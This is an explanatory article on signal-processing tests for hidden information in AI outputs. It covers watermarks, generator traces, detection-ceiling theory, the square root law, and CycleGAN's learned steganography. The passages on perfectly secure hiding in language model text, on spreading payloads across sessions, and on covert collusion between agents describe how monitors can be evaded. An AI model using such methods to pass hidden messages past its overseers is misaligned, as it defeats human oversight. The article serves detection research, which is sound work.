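# Signal-processing tests for hidden information in AI model outputs

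## What counts as hidden information in an output, and how a test for it works

Signal-processing tests for hidden information measure an AI model's output, such as a picture, a recording, a text or a log of an agent's actions, to find information that a person would not notice. Most of these tests come from image forensics and the older study of secret messages, and it is still partly unclear how well they work on sound, text and agent logs.

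Suppose an image generator returns a grey square of 64 by 64 pixels in which every pixel has brightness 128 or 129, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The eye cannot see a difference of one level, so the square looks uniform. But if each 128 stands for a 0 and each 129 for a 1, the square holds 4,096 bits, enough for about 500 characters of plain text. Stretching the contrast until 128 turns black and 129 turns white makes the pattern visible as speckle. The speckle alone proves little, because some image software also leaves one-level variations in flat areas. Judging whether this speckle is unusual requires knowing what grey squares from the same generator normally look like.

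A cover is an innocent output of the kind that could carry a hidden message. The payload is the hidden information, measured in bits. Steganography is hiding a payload so that its presence goes unnoticed. Steganalysis is detecting a payload, with or without reading it. The reference distribution describes the statistics of innocent outputs.

### The prisoners and the warden

Researchers still explain the problem with a story about two prisoners. In the version in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), Alice and Bob want to plan an escape, but all their messages pass through a warden, Eve, who will block the exchange and punish them if anything looks suspicious. Alice uses a secret key she shares with Bob to embed her message in an innocent-looking cover, and Bob uses the key to extract it. Eve has no key, but she only needs to detect that there is a hidden message, not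 read it.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example of hiding information without faint changes to pixels. In the example, equipment monitors a nuclear test ban, and the host country decrypts each transmission to check that it contains only the agreed data. The sender secretly holds two encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts, under the host's key, to the same correct text. The sender uses the first key for a 0 and the second for a 1. The receiver, who knows both keys, encrypts the text with each and learns one bit by seeing which result matches the transmission. The host finds nothing wrong in the decrypted text because the bit lies in the choice between two equally acceptable transmissions. More generally, a sender who can choose among n equally acceptable versions of an output can convey log₂ n bits, so a model with eight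 equally natural wordings for a sentence can hide three bits in its choice of wording.

With AI, the sender may be a model, and the receiver may be another model, a later copy of the same one, or a person. The warden is whoever has to judge the output. Eve runs a blind test, which means she does not know how, or whether, anybody hid anything. A keyed test, run by someone who knows the secret pattern to look for, is much easier. Some tests fall in between. *SPRINT* (2025) describes a way to identify which model made an image from traces already in it, with no added mark. The tester keeps part of the procedure secret because attackers can remove or forge the traces that a public test relies on.

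A warden usually tests a model's outputs because it cannot inspect the network itself. The weights of a commercial model may be closed, or the agent at the other end of a negotiation may belong to another organisation. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026) points out that methods for identifying generators often assume access to model internals or training data, so many of them are of no use to such a warden. Even a developer with full access has some reason to test outputs, because internal inspection can also miss things.

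### Five things a test may find

Alice is a person with a plan, and a model that leaves a strange pattern in its output may have nothing of the kind. A positive result can mean any of the following:

- a deliberate message, which a sender puts in for a receiver, as Alice does;
- a shortcut learned in training, a payload that a model stores in its output because doing so improved its training score, though nobody asked for it;
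- a watermark, which a developer adds so that others can later establish where the output came from;
- a generator trace, a regularity that a model's machinery leaves in its outputs and that gives away their origin without having to carry a message;
- a harmless quirk, a statistical oddity that nobody planned and nobody reads.

Watermarks are probably the payload that a tester will meet most often. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe Google's system, which had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A network adds an invisible pattern to the finished picture, and a second network detects it and reads out several bits. Unlike Alice, the company does not mind people knowing that the mark is there. (Watermarking papers, this one included, use "blind" for detection without the unmarked original at hand. The detector still looks for one particular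 mark, so it is much closer to a keyed test than to Eve's.)

European law now requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, according to the European Commission. The requirement became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), and since 2 December it has also covered systems that were on the market before August (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, providers should in most cases use at least two layers, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, and offer a free detection tool. PPC Land notes an exception for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata. So if a blind test finds a payload in a commercial model's picture, the provider probably put it there to comply with the law.

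Quirks are harder to recognise. In the best-documented case, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of the model GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Any test that compares word counts with those of earlier models could have flagged this. The cause was a reward signal in training, meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. Nobody intended the word as a message, but it still carried information about the user's settings. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so there was a two-in-three chance that a randomly chosen mention came from a user who had picked that personality. Word counts alone could not have revealed the cause. OpenAI found it by comparing the rewards that different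 answers received in training, which an outsider could not have done.

Images have similar quirks. In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) found a regular pattern in pictures from two diffusion models (generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step). The pattern was the 8-by-8 grid that JPEG compression leaves in ordinary photographs, though it looked like a sign of artificial origin. The models had learned to reproduce the grid because their training photographs of bedrooms had all been JPEG-compressed.

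Sometimes people disagree about whether a pattern is hidden information. The company Rumi Technologies found invisible special spaces in text from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models and took them for a watermark, but OpenAI called them a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", according to Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks*. The presence of the characters fits both explanations, so a tester needs more than a pattern's rarity to show that it is a message. The best evidence is a successful decoding. Failing that, it helps to show that the pattern changes with some piece of information and that a receiver acts on it.

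### The four steps of a test

Nearly all the tests follow the same procedure. The tester removes the predictable content from an output, measures what is left, compares the measurement with those from examples without hidden information, and flags the output if the difference exceeds a threshold.

Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, carried out all four steps in a form simple enough to follow by hand. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is an image generator that learns by trying to fool a second network, which tries to tell its pictures from real ones. The researchers took two GANs, one that turned oranges into apples and one that made pictures of kitchens. They ran each image X through a denoising filter f, which keeps the visible scene and drops the fine grain, and subtracted the result from the original. What remains is the residual:

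R = X − f(X)

They assumed that each residual is the sum of a fixed pattern F, the same for every image from that generator, and random noise W that differs from image to image. Averaging many residuals keeps F and shrinks W. If the noise is independent between images, averaging N residuals divides its typical size by √N, which is about 23 for the 512 residuals they used. The averages showed a stable, nearly periodic pattern for each GAN.

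The idea of looking for a generator's pattern came from cameras, whose sensors have small manufacturing flaws that leave a constant mark on every photograph. The test took fresh images from two GANs and computed the correlation of each image's residual with both GANs' patterns. Correlations with the other GAN's pattern scattered around zero, and correlations with the right one were clearly higher, so a threshold between the two groups separated them almost perfectly. For each GAN, the other's images served as the negative examples. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.990 for one GAN and 0.998 for the other.

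Marra and colleagues had a known pattern to correlate with. A tester without one often turns to the spectrum, a description of a signal by how much of each frequency it contains. The Fourier transform computes it. Any row of pixels is a sum of regular waves, some slow and some fast. For each frequency, the transform multiplies the row, pixel by pixel, by a wave of that frequency and adds up the products. Where the brightness rises and falls in step with the wave, the products pile up, and otherwise they largely cancel. For a row of M pixels with values x(0) to x(M−1), the formula is

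X(k) = Σ x(m) · e^(−2πi·k·m/M), with m running from 0 to M−1

where k is the number of full waves that fit into the row. The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so that it does not matter where in its cycle the wave begins. The squared size |X(k)|² is the power at that frequency. For a whole image the waves run in two directions, but the principle is the same.

In one row of the grey square, each of the 64 pixels differs from the average of 128.5 by plus or minus one half. If 128 and 129 alternate, the row matches the fastest frequency, one wave for every two pixels. Multiplying the differences by that wave gives products that all have the same sign and add up to 32 in size, so the power at that frequency is 1,024, and it is zero at all others. If the pixels instead encode an encrypted message, they resemble coin flips, and a total power of 1,024 spreads over all 64 frequencies, about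 16 at each on average. The alternating row therefore produces a sharp peak, while the encrypted row produces a low, even floor that looks like ordinary noise and stands out only if the reference distribution has no noise in the square. Spectra are therefore good at exposing generator traces but much less good at exposing encrypted messages, for which testers count other things, such as how often neighbouring brightness values occur.

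Corvi and colleagues averaged the spectra of residuals over 1,000 images per source. For diffusion models that enlarge a small internal image by a factor of four, they found peaks at multiples of one quarter cycle per pixel, which indicate a pattern that repeats every four pixels.

Current detectors refine the steps without changing their order. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) replaces the plain denoising filter with a neural network that extracts the residual. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) uses the part of a generator that compresses and rebuilds images. It passes the suspect image through this part twice and measures how the residual's energy at each frequency changes between passes. Earlier methods of this kind reduced the result to a single number, such as the total reconstruction error, which let image content and later processing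 obscure the evidence. The newer method is not a pure output test, because it needs a component of the suspected generator.

The third step, comparison, goes wrong most easily. If the suspect image shows a dog and the references show churches, their similarity may depend on the subject rather than the source. *Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026) examines this problem. Processing also affects the comparison. Corvi and colleagues found that strong JPEG compression can hide a generator's traces completely, so references taken directly from the generator are a poor match for pictures that have been shared on a social network.

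The method can also apply to outputs other than images, but its first step needs a good predictor. In an image, neighbouring pixels predict each other. For text, a language model can be the predictor, and the natural counterpart of a residual is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a token (a word or piece of a word). For a log of an agent's actions, what to subtract is less obvious.

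### Error rates

The threshold determines how often the test makes each kind of error. The false-positive rate is the share of outputs without a payload that the test flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of outputs with a payload that it flags. Loosening the threshold so that the test flags more outputs raises both rates, so a true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate. Gowal and colleagues, for instance, compare watermark detectors only after setting each one to flag 0.1% of unmarked images.

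When payloads are rare, even a test with a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one output in 10,000 carries a payload, and a test has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among a million outputs, the test will flag 90 of the 100 that carry a payload and 9,999 that don't, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. Raising the true-positive rate to 100% would still leave that share below 1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%.

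In *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, Provos and Honeyman (2001) investigated newspaper reports that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites. They built a detector for three popular hiding programs, JSteg, JPHide and OutGuess. It raised no false alarms on about 1,500 photographs from a single digital camera. It missed about 2% of the messages hidden with JSteg, 15% to 60% with JPHide, and around 60% with OutGuess. When they then ran it on more than two million eBay images, it flagged about 17,000.

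Provos and Honeyman tried to confirm the 15,000 alarms for JPHide by guessing passwords from a dictionary. The attack recovered the passwords of test images they had planted, but it found no genuine messages. They attributed the alarms partly to their calibration, because many web images were of much lower quality than the camera photographs they had used for it. They thought it most likely that hardly anyone was using steganography on the internet, since some users would surely have chosen weak passwords. That argument is reasonable for people who download a known program, but it would be much weaker for a model that had worked out its own way of hiding information, because a tester would have neither the program nor a dictionary to try.

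## The theoretical limits of tests that see only outputs

A warden who has neither the hiding program nor the password can still compare a suspect output with innocent ones. How much she can learn from this depends on how far the payload shifts the statistics of the outputs. If the shift is small enough, no test will find the payload. This applies to text and action logs as well as pictures.

### Two definitions of secure hiding

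The usual measure of the shift goes back to the cryptographer Christian Cachin, who proposed it in 1998. It compares P_cover, the probability distribution of innocent outputs, with P_stego, the distribution of outputs that carry a payload. Hiding is ε-secure when

D(P_cover ‖ P_stego) ≤ ε

Here D is the relative entropy, a sum over all possible outputs x:

D(P_cover ‖ P_stego) = Σ P_cover(x) · ln(P_cover(x) / P_stego(x))

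The likelihood ratio is the probability that an innocent source produces a given output, divided by the probability that a source hiding information produces it. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of this ratio over innocent outputs, so it measures how strongly a typical innocent output indicates that nothing is hidden. It is zero only if the two sources have identical output distributions. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural.

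Suppose a chatbot opens 50% of its replies with "Sure" without a payload and 55% with one. The relative entropy is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.005 nats per reply. This measures how much the payload changes the frequency of that opening, not the payload's size in bits.

A second measure, total variation, is the largest difference in any one event's probability between the two distributions. For the chatbot, the event with the largest difference is a reply that begins with "Sure", and the total variation is 0.05.

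Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, define security through a game in which a warden tries to detect hidden messages. She may first draw as many innocent samples as she likes. She then gets access to a second source, which either hides messages she chooses or produces innocent outputs of the same length, and she has to say which it is. Her advantage is the absolute difference between her true-positive rate (the probability that she answers "hidden" when the messages are there) and her false-positive rate (the probability that she gives the same answer when they are not). The hiding method is secure if no warden with a given amount of computing time and a given number of queries gets an advantage above some small limit.

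The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. In one example, innocent grey squares like the one in the introduction contain coin-flip noise, while Alice's contains a message encrypted with a 128-bit key. If the warden knows what the message would be, only 2^128 of the 2^4,096 possible patterns could be Alice's. A warden with unlimited computing power could try every key, so Alice's scheme is very insecure under Cachin's definition. No real warden could do this, so the scheme is secure under the computational definition.

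Hopper and colleagues proved that this second kind of hiding is possible if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. In the journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford showed that such hiding requires both one-way functions and the ability to sample innocent outputs.

### The detection ceiling

Cachin's measure leads to a limit on every possible test in three steps.

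1. Whatever a test does internally, it divides all possible outputs into those it flags and those it lets through. The false-positive rate α is the probability of the flagged set under P_cover, and the true-positive rate is its probability under P_stego.
2. Both rates are probabilities of the same event under two distributions, so they can differ by at most the total variation δ. The true-positive rate is therefore at most α + δ.
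3. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that δ is at most √(D/2). If the hiding is ε-secure, then

true-positive rate ≤ α + √(ε/2)

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this ceiling to monitors that see only AI agents' messages, tool calls and timing. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives a version for the area under the curve, which can be at most 1/2 + √(ε/2). Pure guessing gives an area of 1/2.

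With ε = 0.005, as for the chatbot, √(ε/2) is 0.05. A test that flags 1% of innocent replies can therefore catch at most 6% of those with a payload, whether the test is a neural network, a language model acting as judge, or a person reading every word. Contrast stretching, denoising and Fourier transforms cannot raise this limit, because processing an output never increases the relative entropy between the two distributions. Ker (2010) calls this the information processing theorem in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*. A good filter only helps a weak test get closer to the limit.

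The ceiling applies to everything the warden tests at once, and she can test many outputs together. Relative entropies add for independent outputs, so a hundred replies at 0.005 nats each give 0.5 nats. Since √(0.5/2) = 0.5, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% could now be as high as 51%.

The actual detection rate will be much lower than Pinsker's bound. The best test for this chatbot counts the replies that begin with "Sure". In 100 replies, a chatbot without a payload produces about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and one with a payload produces about 55. A rule that flags 62 or more has a false-positive rate of about 1% and detects about one payload in ten. With 1,000 replies, a test with the same false-positive rate detects about 80%, but Pinsker's bound is then above 1 and sets no limit. The bound is therefore useful mainly when it is low, because it then proves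 that detection will fail.

These numbers are also optimistic for the warden, since they apply only if she knows which word to count and how often an innocent chatbot uses it. She may also see only some of the replies. If she sees a random quarter of a hundred independent messages, the relative entropy falls to a quarter of its original value and the possible gain falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

When outputs depend on each other, a test that scores each one separately and adds the scores can miss evidence. A sender might repeat the result of one hidden coin flip in every message. Each message would look normal alone, but a warden who compared them would notice that the result is always the same.

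### The square root law

A sender can lower ε by hiding less. How much less is the subject of the square root law, a family of theorems about hiding methods that do not reproduce the innocent distribution exactly. In the simplest version, which Ker presents, the cover is a row of n independent pixels, each either 0 or 1. An untouched pixel is 1 with probability p. The payload affects m pixels on average, each independently of the others, and an affected pixel is 1 with a different probability q. The theorem describes what happens as the cover grows:

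- if m grows faster than √n, there is a detector whose errors become as rare as anyone likes;
- if m grows more slowly than √n, every detector ends up close to guessing.

The detector in the first half only counts ones. Suppose p is 0.5, q is 0.6, and the payload affects one pixel in 1,000. In a cover of one million pixels, the payload adds about 100 ones, well within the count's standard deviation of 500. In a cover of 100 million pixels, it adds about 10,000, and the standard deviation is 5,000. With 10 billion pixels, the shift is 20 standard deviations and easy to detect. The share of affected pixels is the same in each case, but the shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n.

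The second half follows from the detection ceiling. For small changes, relative entropy is proportional to the square of the change in probability. If the chatbot says "Sure" in 52.5% of replies instead of 55%, the shift from 50% is half as large and the relative entropy is a quarter as large, about 0.00125 nats. A sender who hides half as much in each reply can therefore use four times as many replies with the same total relative entropy. Filler, in his dissertation on hiding messages in digital images, sums up the law this way, as twice the payload in four times the cover. The change per pixel is proportional to m/n, so the relative entropy of the whole cover is proportional to n · (m/n)² = m²/n. The ceiling contains the square root of this, m/√n, so the warden's possible gain shrinks to zero if m/√n does.

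Real pixels are not independent. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proves the law for covers in which each element depends on the one before it, but assumes that the embedding changes are independent of each other. According to Ker, the secret key, which determines where the payload goes, must also grow at least in proportion to the payload. Otherwise, an accurate detector exists even for payloads that would be safe under the law.

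None of these theorems covers a long text or an agent's log, where one choice may depend on another made hours earlier. The evidence that the square root law holds in conditions the theorems don't cover comes from images. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) found in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* that three real hiding methods agreed with the law. Filler plotted JPEG image size against the largest payload that kept a detector's error constant. The payload grew as the size to the power of 0.53 or 0.54, whereas the law predicts 0.5.

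In *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, a student project at Oxford, Vlasov (2019) repeated the 2008 work with newer tools. She used about 9,500 photographs from one camera and 10,000 from seven others, cropped them to a range of sizes, and hid payloads with a method that places its changes where they are hardest to detect. The law still appeared to hold, although a payload proportional to √N · log N, where N is the number of pixels, may fit modern methods slightly better. Vlasov points out that neither a perfect hiding method nor an optimal detector exists for real photographs, so experiments like hers can only approximate the theorem. Cropping is another weakness, because the middle of a photograph may be easier or harder to hide data in than the whole.

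### Is there a safe rate?

Ghanem, who proposes a detector for secretly colluding agents, makes a stronger claim than the detection ceiling. He argues that for any false-positive rate, there is a covert rate r*, in bits per round of interaction, below which no test does better than chance. If he is right, agents that stay below r* could signal indefinitely without being reliably detected.

The square root law contradicts this for any imperfect method. At a fixed rate of r bits per round, the payload after n rounds is r·n. Divided by √n, that is r·√n, which grows without limit however small r is. Ker cites an even stronger result from models by Moulin and colleagues: at a fixed rate, the probability of missing the payload falls exponentially as the cover grows. (His comment is to ask why anyone would hide messages at a fixed rate, then.)

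Something like r* does exist for a record of fixed length. In only 100 rounds, sufficiently faint signalling is almost impossible to detect. But detection gets gradually harder as the rate falls, with no sharp threshold, and the rate that counts as faint depends on the length of the record. A warden with 100 times as many rounds can detect a rate about a tenth as high. Ghanem infers a permanent threshold from a correct ceiling without taking this into account. He also has no measurements to support the threshold, since he labels all the results in his tables as placeholders.

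The difference matters for the kind of collusion that worries him. In one of his examples, suppliers' agents secretly agree on who should win each round of an auction, which takes a few bits per round. The cartel must keep signalling for as long as it operates, so evidence against it accumulates. Evidence does not accumulate in this way from a one-off signal, such as a single bit that tells another agent to start copying data.

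However, accumulating evidence only helps a warden who keeps records across sessions. Ghanem notes that agents can spread a payload across sessions, which defeats any test that starts over each session. A warden who keeps records must still combine many weak results into one verdict, and in 2010 Ker listed how to do this well as an open problem.

### Perfectly secure hiding

If P_stego is identical to P_cover, ε is zero and the true-positive rate cannot exceed the false-positive rate. Testing more outputs does not help, because ε multiplied by any number of outputs is still zero. The square root law no longer applies, and the safe payload grows in proportion to the amount of cover.

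For photographs, this is mostly a theoretical worry. Matching the distribution of real photographs exactly requires knowing it exactly, and Filler reports Rainer Böhme's argument that it may be unknowable. When Filler wrote, nobody had built a perfectly secure method for natural images.

A language model computes the probability of every possible next token, so whoever runs it has access to the distribution of its text. According to Denamganaï, work by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues in 2023 shows that language models admit perfectly secure schemes, which hide messages without changing that distribution. A blind test that uses only the text therefore cannot prove that the text is free of hidden messages, and can at best rule out less careful ways of hiding them.

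Such schemes, however, require the sender and receiver to share a secret that the warden lacks. Denamganaï mentions a key, a sampler or a convention. Two AI agents from different companies may have had no chance to agree on one in advance, as two people could. Copies of the same model are a harder case because, he warns, their shared weights could carry a convention.

The sender also needs the right kind of access to innocent outputs. Hopper and colleagues assume that the sender can draw independent samples from a source, and can rewind the source to sample again from the same point. They call this assumption the weakest part of their constructions, because a human writer, for instance, may be unable to produce independent samples. Software can easily rewind a language model, but a deployed model does not usually control its own sampling, because it supplies the probabilities and other software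 picks each token at random. So perfect hiding seems more realistic for a person who runs a model, or for an agent that can run another model as a tool, than for a model that is just answering questions.

The cover must also contain some randomness. Filler gives the digits of π as an example of a useless cover, because anyone can spot a wrong digit. The output of a model that always picks the most likely token is about as bad a cover if the warden can rerun the model on the same input.

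Finally, perfect hiding requires the sender and the warden to agree on what innocent text looks like. Text that perfectly imitates a language model will still stand out where the warden expects a human author. A payload that a model learned to embed as a shortcut in training will probably be far from perfectly hidden, since nothing in ordinary training pushes the model to match the innocent distribution exactly.

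### When there is no reference distribution

Everything so far assumes that the warden knows P_cover. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that she cannot know it for the free-form reasoning of language models. To collect innocent reasoning, she would already have to know which samples are innocent, which is what the test is meant to determine. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models and training methods, so a reference from one model may not suit another.

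Testers often ask a second model whether the reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues object that hidden content can look entirely normal, and that strange text may be a harmless product of training. They cite reasoning from OpenAI's o3 that contained oddly chosen words, and say it is unclear whether this was harmless or an attempt to encode something.

An error in the warden's model of innocent outputs matters more as she collects more outputs. Suppose she believes that innocent chatbots open 50% of their replies with "Sure", but a recent update has raised the true figure to 55%. The error hardly affects a test on one reply, but on 1,000 replies, a test set to a false-positive rate of 1% will flag about 80% of innocent chatbots. Collecting more replies makes a faint payload easier to detect, but it also makes a small error in the model look like a payload, and the warden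 cannot tell which of the two she has found. This is also a practical limit on the square root law, under which detection becomes certain only if the warden has a good enough model of innocent outputs.

With photographs, neither the sender nor the warden knows the true distribution, though the warden can take her own pictures with the same camera and be sure that they contain no message. With a language model, the sender may have the exact distribution, while the warden has only a rough estimate because she does not know the prompt or perhaps even the model.

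Despite this objection, a developer can compare a model's reasoning with that of an earlier version, or compare tasks where the model has a reason to hide something with tasks where it has none. Ghanem plans a similar comparison, with a threshold based on control runs in which the agents have no incentive to collude. These comparisons detect differences, so they will miss a model that always hides information. Anwar and colleagues avoid needing a reference by measuring how much more a message helps an agent that can decode it than one that cannot.

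### When payloads are rare

Even with a perfect reference, the detection ceiling limits only the error rates. How many alarms are real also depends on the share of outputs that carry a payload, π:

share of real alarms = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · α)

where TPR is the true-positive rate. With one payload in 10,000 outputs and a false-positive rate of 1%, as in the introduction's example, under 1% of alarms are real even at a true-positive rate of 0.95.

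For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one in 10,500 outputs without a payload. No test of single replies could come close to that for the chatbot that says "Sure" slightly too often, so the warden would have to judge whole chatbots instead. If one chatbot in 10,000 carried a payload, she would need about 2,900 replies from each chatbot to catch 95% of those that did, with half of her alarms correct.

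## Trained models that hid information without being told to

Information that models learn to hide as a shortcut during training should be easier to find than the theoretical limits suggest. This was true of an image translator that hid details of photographs in maps, because simple contrast enhancement exposed the signal. It is less clear for language models that pass on preferences through lists of numbers, because nobody has found a way to make that signal visible in the lists.

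### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN is a method for translating pictures of one kind into another without matched pairs of examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and about 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map Fx, and a second, G, turns maps into photographs.

As in any GAN, training rewards each generator for producing outputs that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real. Training also penalises any difference between a photograph x and GFx, the result of passing x through F and then G. The same applies to maps that go through G and then F.

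The second part is meant to keep the translation faithful, since G cannot put a road back in the right place if F drew it in the wrong one. But maps leave out details that photographs contain, such as the colour of a roof, so many photographs correspond to a single map. If F draws a red roof and a white roof as identical grey blocks, G has to guess the colour, and each wrong guess incurs a penalty. If F instead draws the red roof with brightness 200 and the white one with 201, G can learn to restore both, and the discriminator will probably not react to the difference. Training adjusts both networks to lower the total penalty, so it gradually builds a shared code, even though the objective does not require one.

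The researchers became suspicious because the reconstructions contained details that weren't visible in the maps. One photograph, which was not in the training data, showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was solid grey on the generated map, yet the reconstructed photograph had all the dots in the right places. The same thing happened with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and with other datasets. They could notice this only because they had G, which worked as a decoder, and a warden with only the map would not have had this clue.

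### How contrast enhancement exposed the signal

Chu and colleagues looked for the missing dots with adaptive histogram equalization, which stretches the contrast separately around each pixel. For example, a patch of nine pixels from a grey area might have brightness values of 200, 201, 200 in the top row, 202, 201, 200 in the middle and 201, 200, 202 at the bottom. Stretching the contrast can spread these values further apart, which makes the small differences between them easier to see.

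1. Count the pixels at each brightness level.
2. For each level, count the pixels that are at that level or darker. This running total is c.
3. Give each level the new brightness 255 · (c − c₀) / (n − c₀), where c₀ is the running total for the darkest level and n is the number of pixels in the patch.
4. Keep the result only for the pixel in the middle, then move on to the next pixel and repeat the calculation with the patch around it.

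| Old brightness | Pixels | Running total | New brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 201 | 3 | 7 | 153 |
| 202 | 2 | 9 | 255 |

The middle pixel goes from 201 to 153. More importantly, levels that were one step apart are now more than 100 steps apart, a difference anyone can see.

The last step makes the method adaptive. Equalizing the whole picture at once can leave a faint pattern invisible. If the nine pixels were part of a 900-pixel picture whose other pixels were all clearly darker or brighter, levels 200 and 202 would still be only one or two steps apart after equalization.

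The calculation uses only the order of the brightness levels, so a patch with values of 200, 210 and 220 in the same arrangement would give the same result. The enhanced picture therefore does not show how strong the original pattern was, and faint noise from a harmless source also appears as bold speckle. For this reason, Chu and colleagues also enhanced a real map from the training data for comparison. The generated map had a fine-grained texture that the real one lacked, even in areas that had looked empty.

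This comparison of a generated map with a real one was made by eye, so it gives no error rates. The texture could also have been just a trace left by the generator, so Chu and colleagues had to experiment with G to find out whether the texture carried information.

### What noise revealed about the signal

They added random noise z to the generated map and measured how much the reconstructed photograph changed:

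V = E‖G(Fx + z) − GFx‖

The double bars stand for the size of the difference between the two reconstructions, and E for the average over 50 photographs. The researchers varied the strength of the noise, ε, and its spatial correlation, σ, which determines how smoothly the noise changes from one pixel to the next.

The damage neared its maximum once ε reached 3/256, about three levels on the usual brightness scale. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. But when the noise was spatially smooth, with σ at 2 or above, V quickly fell to its minimum.

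Noise does the most damage when it resembles the signal that G depends on. Rapidly varying noise ruined the reconstruction and slowly varying noise hardly affected it, so most of the information about the photograph must lie in faint differences between neighbouring pixels. These differences form a high-frequency, low-amplitude signal. Adaptive histogram equalization suits such a signal because it amplifies small differences within a small area.

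A high V does not prove there is a payload, because tiny disturbances can also disrupt neural networks that decode nothing. Another experiment gives better evidence. The researchers made two edited copies of a photograph of a grass field, each with a tree added in a different place. They ran both copies through F and recorded how each new map differed from the original. When they added both differences to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artefacts. Particular changes in the faint signal therefore represented particular objects.

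The same experiment showed why a blind test would struggle to read this code. Adding a tree changed the map far beyond the tree's location, so a tester could not match parts of the signal to parts of the scene. When the researchers added the difference that encoded a tree to another map, it did not reliably produce a tree, so a tester could not build a dictionary of patterns, as one can with a GAN's fixed pattern.

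For any photograph they chose, Chu and colleagues could also find a faint signal that, when added to almost any map, made G produce that photograph. The required signal became weaker as training went on, which indicates that training made G more responsive to such signals while F was learning to embed them.

### Filtering the signal out

If the hidden information lies in fine detail, removing that detail between the two networks should make the code useless, and training should stop producing it. In *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, Porav, Musat and Newman (2019) placed a denoising network between the two generators of a system that translated daytime scenes into night-time ones.

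In *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), Utz, Weise and colleagues compared this denoiser with a simpler filter. They wanted synthetic microscope images of cell nuclei to train a nucleus detector. One network in their CycleGAN turned masks, which show the position and shape of each nucleus, into realistic images, and a second network turned the images back into masks. In one severe case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, yet the second network restored a mask full of nuclei almost perfectly. Adaptive histogram equalization again revealed a pattern in areas that looked empty.

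Their filter uses the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform also used in JPEG compression, to express an image as a sum of cosine waves. The filter then sets the upper half of the frequencies to zero and converts the result back into an image. Only the second generator received the filtered image, while the discriminator still received the full one.

Utz and colleagues then trained a detector on the synthetic images from each version and tested it on real ones. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of nuclei detected. They counted a detection as correct only if it overlapped enough with the true nucleus, using a lenient threshold (0.5) and a strict one (0.75). The table shows averages over three runs on the more varied of their two datasets.

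| Treatment between the networks | F1, lenient threshold | F1, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| Denoising network | 74.7% | 62.4% |
| Added noise | 50.3% | 44.5% |

The results with added noise varied so much between runs that their average means little. The filter helped mainly by preventing false detections, raising the share of detections that were correct from 49.9% to 85.6% at the strict threshold. Without the filter, the detector had learned from masks that contained nuclei missing from the images. On a more uniform dataset, where the networks hid less, the filter raised F1 only from 92.1% to 94.1% at the lenient threshold and from 77.3% to 85.7% at the strict one.

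These scores measure how useful the images are, not how much payload is left. Utz and colleagues relied on inspecting examples to assess the payload. The restored masks closely matched the images after low-pass filtering, but some nuclei restored after denoising still had no counterpart in the image, so the denoiser had reduced the hiding without ending it. The low-pass filter leaves the lower half of the frequencies untouched, and a visual check cannot rule out a weaker code there.

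*StegoGAN* (2024) describes an image translator that uses hidden information to avoid adding objects that have no counterpart in the source picture.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

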